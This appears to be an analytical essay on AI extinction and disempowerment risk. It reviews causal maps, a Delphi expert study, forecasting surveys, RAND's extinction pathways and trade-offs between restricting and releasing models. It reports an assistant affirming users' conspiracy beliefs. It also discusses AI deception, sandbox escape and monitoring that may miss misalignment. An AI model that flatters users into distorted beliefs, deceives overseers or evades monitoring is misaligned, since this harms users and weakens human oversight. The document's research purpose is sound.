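Most stories of extinction by AI involve a short causal chain. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this kind of risk decisive, because one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The standard example is a superintelligence that uses up the world's resources, including the atoms in human bodies, to make paper clips. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society over a long period until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

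Decisive and accumulative risks produce quite different maps. In the decisive case, nearly every arrow starts from the superintelligence. It can reach all the important infrastructure, the effects of its actions spread quickly, and each success makes the next one easier. In the accumulative case, harms begin in particular places and build up. Only some systems depend on AI, and the arrows run in many directions between AI systems, markets and governments.

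Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2035. Deepfakes are nearly indistinguishable from real footage, and criminals hack smart fridges and mirrors. Constant surveillance makes people censor themselves and trust institutions less, while automated trading makes markets more volatile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. If a sequence like this is realistic, much of what AI ethics researchers study also matters to people who care only about existential catastrophe.

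However, an attack on that scale would be a disaster for any society. The earlier harms make it somewhat easier to carry out, since hacked household devices can help with the attack, but they mainly make recovery harder. In Benthall's formula for risk, they mostly raise *V*, the vulnerability of what is exposed. The scenario doesn't show how much they matter, because it doesn't show whether a society with honest media and trusted institutions could have recovered from the same blackout. Some of the earlier harms might even reduce the risk, because surveillance that destroys trust could also catch the attackers.

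Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total. The comparison is only partly convincing, because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to a measurable stock in the atmosphere, but nobody has identified a similar stock to which deepfakes, market crashes and discrimination all add. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedback loops and check the models against historical data. They also need to find early signs that a society is close to a tipping point.

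### When institutions stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop serving people once they no longer need human work, does not require a final shock. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI will get better at pursuing any reward a system already offers for harming people, and that trouble in one system will spread to the others. If economies, states and cultures all drift away from serving people at once, people may be unable to secure what they need to survive, which can lead to extinction.

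The argument about culture is that ideas have until now needed people to think them up and pass them on, so an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to run short of them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss material among themselves could keep such an idea going without human followers. The argument about states is that regimes have fallen because soldiers would not fire on a crowd, and a government with automated security forces would not face that danger.

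Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments rely less on citizens' work but still need human soldiers and officials. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent heavily on jobs and benefits for citizens. These two countries fit the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people have money but little say. Norway fits neither outcome, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and it remained one. These cases suggest that a government's need for its people is one of several influences on how it treats them, and that institutions built while that need is strong can survive after it weakens.

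Disempowerment could also lead to catastrophe by removing independent checks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control at the scale of humanity as the sum of many local decisions to hand work to AI, most of them sensible on their own. It adds that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. Suppose three agencies watch for signs of an engineered virus, and each misses one outbreak in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same outbreak once in a thousand times. If all three hand the job to the same AI system and it also misses one in ten, the chance that an outbreak goes undetected is a hundred times higher, even though each agency is as accurate as before.

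Other accounts of this route leave out steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes from capable AI to its widespread use, then to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot afford to survive. But people without jobs can live on savings, pensions or benefits, as retired people do, so the map needs a step in which they lose those too. In one story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons in 2030, take over nearly all remaining work and eventually outnumber people in the electorate. They could do so only if legislators gave them the vote, which would be much easier to prevent than automation.

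*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a different criticism, that the argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today to notice and correct their own drift. That assumption is too generous if institutions already serve some people badly. A group with little say now would also have less influence to lose and fewer ways to report problems. This is one of the more plausible links between equity and disempowerment, because it explains how unfairness today could weaken the response to disempowerment later.

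### From unfairness to catastrophe

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell call racism, misinformation, election interference and other injustices "risk factors" for humanity's ability to function and survive in *TASRA* (2023), their taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. They borrow the logic of a fault tree and sort risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they meant to cause it. One category covers harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. They give the example of the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many companies wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

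Two fictional stories illustrate this category. In one, employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, which treats unemployment as a sign of criminality, so they investigate and arrest more unemployed people. The arrests then lead the algorithm to rate those people as even riskier. A researcher could check the mechanism behind each step, and together the steps show how a biased prediction can cause the outcome it predicts.

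Critch and Russell then say that all of humanity could become "similarly disempowered". In their second story, companies automate their management and then nearly everything else, because those that keep human workers cannot compete. Automated mines, factories and freight firms trade mostly with one another. Living standards rise at first, but the companies gradually stop serving people and eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

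Competition drives the second story, which would unfold the same way even if every hiring algorithm were fair. The stories show that AI could disempower some people unfairly and could disempower everyone, but not that one leads to the other. The claim that injustice is a risk factor for human survival therefore rests on a single sentence in the paper.

The claim could still be right. Patients refusing vaccines is one possible mechanism, and researchers could test it by comparing vaccination rates in places where medical software has failed a particular group with rates in places where it has not. People who lose out from AI may also have less reason to support any government's rules on it, including safety rules. Until someone studies links like these, a programme concerned only with extinction has some reason to fund such studies, but little reason to fund work on bias in general.

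### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?*, published by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences in August 2026, criticises the causal maps of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback loops that make matters worse. But people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as the English textile workers known as Luddites did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as farm workers did when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Countries also differ. The European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security might soften job losses, and China's government could control both AI and what the public hears about it. Jedlička therefore expects many branching futures instead of one smooth decline.

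He also thinks fear of advanced AI could sharply change society before the technology arrives, a change he calls a "social singularity". A prediction that people will lose control might then turn out false because it provoked a movement strong enough to stop AI development.

The earlier accounts include some feedback that limits harm, so the charge that they include only harmful feedback is a little too strong. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh mentions negative feedback that contains a crisis up to some threshold, and asks how anyone would know the threshold was near. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, though as Jedlička points out, they expect AI-run security forces to contain it. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say how strong resistance might be or when it would work, so the main criticism still holds.

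History supports Jedlička's view that people resist, but it is less clear that their resistance succeeds. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of bargaining power will fade. If they are right, people have to win lasting rules while employers and governments still need them. The local campaigns that blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects in early 2026 suggest that people can still resist effectively, at least against physical construction.

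Competition is a further obstacle. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that stopping people from using AI would be much harder than stopping companies from developing it, because firms and countries that hold back fall behind those that do not. This weakens Jedlička's argument about differences between countries but does not refute it, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence, and one large bloc that kept people in charge would prevent that for as long as it survived the competition.

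Jedlička also expects that resistance may turn violent, within or between countries, and such a conflict could itself become a global catastrophe. Suppose that in the worked example resistance halves the chance of disempowerment, but the conflict raises the chance of catastrophe in futures without disempowerment from 5 to 7 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe then rises from 7 to 7.8 per cent. The critique is a good reason to think smooth disempowerment is less likely than people who warn of it suggest, but it does not show that the future is safer overall. Jedlička acknowledges that he offers no systematic way to build scenarios, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before any revolt.

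### Measuring disempowerment

The most detailed measurements so far concern individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude assistant from one week of December 2025. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Potential to distort beliefs was the problem most often rated severe, in 0.076 per cent of conversations. In some of these, the assistant affirmed users' beliefs that governments or relatives were conspiring against them.

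The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

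The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use. The ratings are fairly rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

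The study also provides evidence for parts of a feedback loop. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower got more approval than average. Developers often train assistants on people's preferences, and in the study, a model trained to predict such preferences sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer. If developers rely on these signals, later assistants could become more disempowering and win still more approval. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower became more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But the mix of users giving feedback may have changed, so this does not show that training caused the rise.

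Sharma and colleagues suggest how these effects on users might connect to humanity's loss of control over its institutions. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams defer to the AI on questions of value, important work will gradually stop reflecting what people care about. The conversations offer no evidence about that step, and the low risk in software, where much of the paid work happens, counts slightly against it.

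Kulveit and colleagues propose measures closer to the outcome, such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture they produce and how large a part they play in making law. An increase in these measures would not always mean a loss of control. For example, a government that used AI to draft every bill would be delegating that work, but voters could still remove it at the next election.

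### Where causal maps go wrong

Researchers can easily claim that one harm leads to another without explaining how. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that a culture at odds with human interests produces bad politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI, which damages culture further. This spiral stops if any of the four links is missing or has the opposite effect. The paper's evidence is that social media algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections. Even if that is true, it supports only the link from culture to politics. Bad politics could just as well slow the adoption of AI, for example if a populist government banned it to protect jobs.

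A map can also have too many arrows to help anyone choose what to do, since ten boxes allow up to 90. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes human agency decaying in the economy, politics and culture at once, with each decline worsening the others. This account may be right, but it doesn't show a planner where to start. One remedy is to delete any arrow for which nobody can name an observation that would count against it, then give each remaining arrow a direction, a rough strength and a delay. The arrows worth studying are those whose strength is uncertain and would change the programme's plans.

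Double counting is harder to spot. Because the outcomes overlap, the chance of disempowerment or catastrophe in the worked example is 24 per cent, not 27. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids the problem by splitting existential risk into two parts that cannot overlap:

*P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E and not C)*

Here *E* is any existential outcome, *C* is a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. Suppose *P(C)* is 7 per cent and *Q* is 90 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe. *P(E)* is then 0.7 per cent from the catastrophe (10 per cent of 7 per cent) plus 5 per cent from the loss of influence without one, or 5.7 per cent in total. A planner who considered only catastrophes would miss most of this risk.

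Teams can also count the same success twice. Suppose 3 per cent of futures contain a catastrophe that requires both a lethal virus and a government too weak to respond. A biosecurity team that made such viruses impossible would prevent all of these catastrophes, and so would a team that fixed the government. If each team reports a reduction of three percentage points, the programme appears to have reduced the risk by six points, twice its original size. The programme should estimate the effect of both teams together, and then how much the risk would rise if it cut either one.

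## Estimating how likely and how severe each outcome is

The worked example used invented probabilities. Real estimates are easier to make for some outcomes than others. Anyone with access to a hiring program can test it for bias, but human extinction has no past cases to study. A broad programme therefore needs several kinds of evidence, and its researchers must not assume that the outcomes with the best data are the most serious.

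### Matching the evidence to the outcome

Researchers can measure unfair treatment with an audit, in which they give a system matched cases that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's surname. This gives a rate that they can scale up. In a hypothetical case, if a program wrongly rejects an extra 3 in every 100 qualified applicants from one group, and 200,000 of them apply each year, an extra 6,000 people are wrongly rejected each year. Databases of reported incidents help researchers discover new kinds of unfairness but are a poor guide to how common it is. Rejected applicants seldom learn that a program was at fault, and a rise in reports may only mean that journalists have started looking.

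Any such total depends on what would have happened without the system. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statistical formula for kidney function. Some versions overestimate how well certain groups' kidneys work, so those patients are less likely to get transplants and more likely to die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. An auditor who compares the formula with a perfect test will find far more harm than one who compares it with no test.

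Economic data are well suited to estimating how unequally AI's benefits and burdens are shared. Governments and markets publish long series on wages, profits and electricity prices, though these seldom show how much of a change AI caused. The figures are also easy to misquote. According to the trade publication PPC Land, one expert wrote that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 stock index had roughly quadrupled in five years, to about 38 per cent. Their share was already above a quarter in 2020, so the increase was far smaller.

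To assess loss of control, developers and outside groups test whether a model can, for instance, deceive a tester or break out of a sealed environment. The results don't give the probability of a disaster, which also depends on what the model has access to and who is monitoring it. A threat model includes these conditions in the steps that lead from a capability to a disaster, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends designing separate assessments for each stage of a pathway. Tests of models would miss most of gradual disempowerment, which would show up in data on institutions.

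The usual way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is a structured forecast. Organisers ask many people how likely a precisely worded event is by a fixed date, then score the answers once the date passes. People with excellent records on such questions are called superforecasters. A question's wording can determine whether an event counts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because both models were already on the market.

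Researchers can also estimate severity without agreeing on a probability. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would be most useful for survivable catastrophes, whose costs fall on things that already have prices.

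### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, is the broadest attempt to put AI's harms on one scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

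For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new protections specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The study's probability of catastrophic harm is the average number of points the experts gave to the catastrophic level.

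| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |
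| Discrimination | over 5% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design, whether a person misuses them or the system acts on its own. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to attack. An attack with a biological weapon that AI helped build would fit both, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 risks turns catastrophic.

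The order of the top few risks is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralisation. These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts are right.

Discrimination scores low partly because the headline figure measures the probability of catastrophe. One expert gave a 70 per cent probability to substantial harm from discrimination and 30 per cent to severe harm, citing AI systems that decide on jobs, loans and medical care. That expert was certain of serious harm but added nothing to the probability of catastrophe. A planner who read only the catastrophe column would see a minor problem. Of the 125 people who rated misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values, some thought it unlikely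 but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current designs.

The second scenario is weak evidence of what protection would achieve. The risks whose estimates fell furthest also started highest and had the most room to fall, so the larger drops may not mean that experts expected efforts to work best on those risks. The scenario's description was brief, so the experts probably imagined different policies, and nobody asked them which measures would work.

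The study also covered who is exposed, which matters for equity. Experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of 14 economic sectors, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. One expert objected that a biased lending system makes the bank vulnerable but the person refused a loan even more vulnerable, a difference that ratings by sector do not capture.

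### What "catastrophic" includes

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. Four of them are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
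| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

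Experts had to rate each risk by the highest level that any of its possible harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. If two million workers each lost one year's salary of $50,000, the $100 billion total would put the risk at the same level as extinction and one level above apartheid-like conditions in a single country.

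The survey gives no basis for estimating how much of the 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities refers to extinction. If one catastrophe in a hundred killed everyone, the figure would include about a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction, and if one in ten thousand did, it would include about a 0.002 per cent chance.

The $100 billion threshold is also much easier to reach than the threshold of one million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may belong nearer to 100 million deaths. They had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, because some risks cause more damage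 than that every year. As a result, a $50 billion loss now falls between two levels.

The study's other summary figure, average severity, treats each step up the scale as equally large, although the top step can separate thousands of deaths from billions. In the example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and taking the weighted average gives 2.55. On this measure, a risk certain to cause substantial harm would score 3, and so would a risk with even odds of negligible and catastrophic harm. Counting only deaths, the first could kill at most 99 people, while the second would kill at least 500,000 on average.

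The power centralisation category combines outcomes that a broad programme needs to separate. It covers both the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits, so its 18 per cent could reflect fears of dictatorship or of shareholders becoming very rich.

### The gap with forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments, in which participants give probabilities for a common set of questions, produce far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own highest estimate is at least 60 times as large. They attribute the difference partly to the threshold for a catastrophe, which was about 800 million deaths in one tournament.

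The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is a better test because the same panel considered two thresholds, and the threshold alone changed the median estimate about thirtyfold. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 2 per cent.

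| Forecasters and assumption | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption about AI progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The threshold probably does not explain the whole gap. The panel put the chance of the smaller event happening by 2031 at one in four, apparently assuming that it happens at all. Multiplying that by 62 per cent gives about 15 per cent, which is below the Delphi figures for at least six individual risks. It should be well above the figure for any single risk, because it covers every kind of AI accident or attack, even one that kills only 50 people.

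Some of the remaining difference arises because the Delphi percentages are means, while the survey reports medians. If nine people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 20 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent but the mean is 2.1 per cent, about twenty times as high. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes, and this kind of disagreement separates the mean from the median. Their scale also counts surveillance and democratic collapse, which the survey's smaller event excludes.

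The choice of experts may also affect the estimates. Some Delphi participants nominated themselves, and all of them rated only their own subjects, which they may be unusually worried about. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But in the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 per cent chance, compared with 62 per cent from experts and 35 per cent from the public.

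The AI models' forecasts come from a dashboard that the institute launched in September 2026. A month or two earlier, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. These estimates are worth recording, especially because models can update them constantly, but they are not independent, since the models were presumably trained on much of the same text, including earlier forecasts by people. Neither people nor AI models have a track record on questions about 2050.

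A forecast also needs to include its assumption about AI progress, because otherwise two planners could cite the same expert panel and disagree about whether AI is the main danger. If AI remains a capable assistant, the experts attribute about 30 per cent of all global catastrophic risk this century to it. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, they attribute about two-thirds of that risk to it.

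Few forecasts address disempowerment directly. In the survey's closest forecast, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Some respondents thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. This is useful evidence about whether people will have a fair say, but it is only indirect evidence about disempowerment, because an authoritarian government can fall and humanity as a whole might still control its future.

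### From catastrophe to extinction

To get the chance of extinction from a forecast that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity, a planner also has to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is to kill everyone. Suppose the planner accepts the experts' 2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. If one in twenty killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.1 per cent, and if half did, it would be 1 per cent. To choose between these figures, the planner has to know what could kill the last survivors.

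In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined three ways AI might contribute to human extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They did not estimate probabilities. They could not show that AI would definitely be able to kill everyone in any of these ways, but they could not rule it out. Extinction would be hard to cause because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

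They concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping or not noticing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Researchers can look for each of these, which makes the study more useful to a planner than another probability estimate would have been. But requiring extinction as an objective leaves out some routes, such as the one in Critch and Russell's story, where automated companies use up the world's oxygen although no system sets out to kill anyone.

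*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not establish that it could kill everyone. An argument for extinction must also explain why efforts to intervene, survive and recover would all fail. Permanent disempowerment requires a different argument because it can happen without mass death, so RAND's doubts that AI could kill everyone are no reason to think disempowerment unlikely.

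### The objection that the evidence is missing

Some critics think numerical estimates of existential risk are worthless because nothing supports them. El Louadi (2025) makes this case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The usual argument for extinction by AI is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate, become superintelligent, and turn out to have goals lethally different from ours. El Louadi argues that nobody has observed any of these steps, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the first. According to El Louadi, attempts at self-improvement levelled off after a cycle or two, people devised every major advance in AI design, and performance rose smoothly with computing power.

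El Louadi classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks, and superintelligence and misalignment as speculative ones that deserve less attention. The distinction is useful, but the observable category also includes speculation. Its entry for the current impact on labour is more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is an estimate of what AI might do to employment, not a count of people who have lost work.

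Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. El Louadi notes that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold, but gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 per cent. The claim that people devise every advance has also quickly become dated, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, although people still supervise it.

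The central argument is that decades without these phenomena should make people more sceptical. That is correct in principle, but how much more sceptical depends on how likely the signs were to have appeared by now. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent belief that advanced AI will prove uncontrollable. If such a danger had an 80 per cent chance of producing clear warnings by now, seeing none should cut the belief to about 2 per cent. If the chance was only 10 per cent, the belief should fall to about 9 per cent. For most of those sixty years no AI system came close to the abilities in question, so the lack of warnings is only slight evidence against the danger.

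On 20 October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this claim is true, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

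The review supports El Louadi's view of the present danger. But El Louadi also wrote that standard techniques were cutting catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude each year. METR's doubts about detection make any record of such progress harder to trust, because if monitoring can miss misalignment, finding little of it is weak evidence that little exists.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has a shorthand for why this matters:

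*G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)*

Here *C_AI* is what AI systems can do at time *t*, *C_control* is people's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt them, and *G* is the gap between the two. *C_AI* and *C_control* have no agreed units, so the formula cannot produce a number. In the formula's terms, METR thinks the gap is tolerable mainly because *C_AI* is low, which is a reason to expect that judgement to stop holding as models improve. Neither the formula nor METR's judgement gives a probability of extinction.

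### Recording uncertainty

A programme that ranks harms by the quality of the evidence will favour biased hiring over loss of control, whichever matters more. Multiplying probability by severity creates the opposite bias. For example, if a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people has a 1 per cent chance of happening, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 5 per cent, the expected toll is eight million deaths, with a range of 80,000 to 40 million. Even the lowest figure would rank far above the 6,000 unfair rejections that a hiring audit might find.

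It helps to record likelihood, severity and strength of evidence separately, and to leave each harm in its own units. The entries for the hiring program and for an AI catastrophe might look like this:

| | Biased hiring program (invented figures) | AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 6,000 people wrongly rejected each year | 2% chance |
| Variation | 4,000–8,000, depending on the sample | 1% with slow AI progress, 5% with rapid |
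| Evidence | Audit with matched applications | Median of an expert panel, May–June 2026 |
| Left out | Programs that nobody has audited | Smaller catastrophes, and disempowerment with survivors |
| What would change it | A second audit, or data on how many employers use the program | Tests showing new capabilities, or failures of monitoring |

The row for what an estimate leaves out helps keep hard-to-measure harms from being overlooked. People tend to count an empty cell as zero when they add up a column, so a planner with no figure for gradual disempowerment should enter a wide range or "unknown", and name the data that would reduce the uncertainty. The same applies to unmeasured unfairness. For example, a programme that has audited only English-language systems has almost no evidence about how AI treats people who use other languages.

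Speculative harms need a different approach, in which each entry lists the steps from today's systems to the outcome and the evidence for each step, so that readers can spot unsupported steps even when the overall estimate is alarming. If the case for an entry depends on the high end of its range, researchers should note this. They should also report the spread of forecasts alongside the average, because the average alone doesn't show whether panel members all estimated 2 per cent or were split between 0.1 and 20 per cent.

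Programmes that reuse the Delphi scale could improve it by splitting its top level into separate lines for extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity, permanent loss of political control and a $100 billion loss. Experts would then rate every kind of harm instead of only the worst, so the ratings would record a risk of mass unemployment even where there was also a risk of war. This would lengthen an already demanding survey, so a small programme might cover five or six risks instead of 24.

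Every entry also needs a date and a trigger for review. For loss of control, the release of a much more capable model is a better trigger than the end of the financial year, because METR's reassurance depends on what models could do in mid-2026. Similarly, an audit of hiring software is out of date once the supplier updates it.

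## Comparing measures that reduce one harm and increase another

Recording each harm in its own units makes it hard for a planner to judge the many AI policies that reduce one harm and increase another. Better measurement helps, but it can't determine how many avoided deaths would justify keeping a useful technology from people who need it.

### Restriction, delay and open release

Anthropic's strongest public model comes in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its work in the riskier parts of cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says these restrictions exist because people could use the model's abilities in these fields for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

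The restriction also concentrates those abilities in a few organisations. In June 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported roughly 200 trusted partners in more than 15 countries. Security teams can now apply, so the number has presumably grown, but a hospital that does not qualify must still defend its network with weaker tools. Governments also influence who gets access. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that the American government opposed Anthropic's pledge to give more companies access to Mythos. It adds that most closed models come from American companies or from Chinese ones under government control, which worries people in Europe and the global South.

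*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that, as a general principle, access to an AI system should narrow as its capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Anyone could use deliberately limited models anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use the strongest. The paper also warns against restricting weak systems because of worries about strong ones. That protects access for students and casual users but does not help people whose problems require the strongest models.

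Slowing AI development sets up a different conflict. It gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but people whom advanced AI might have saved die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

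*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent. When waiting makes the launch safer, a delay can be worthwhile, and many versions of his model favour a pause of months or a few years once the system exists and researchers can test it. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, old or sick have less to lose and are more likely to die waiting.

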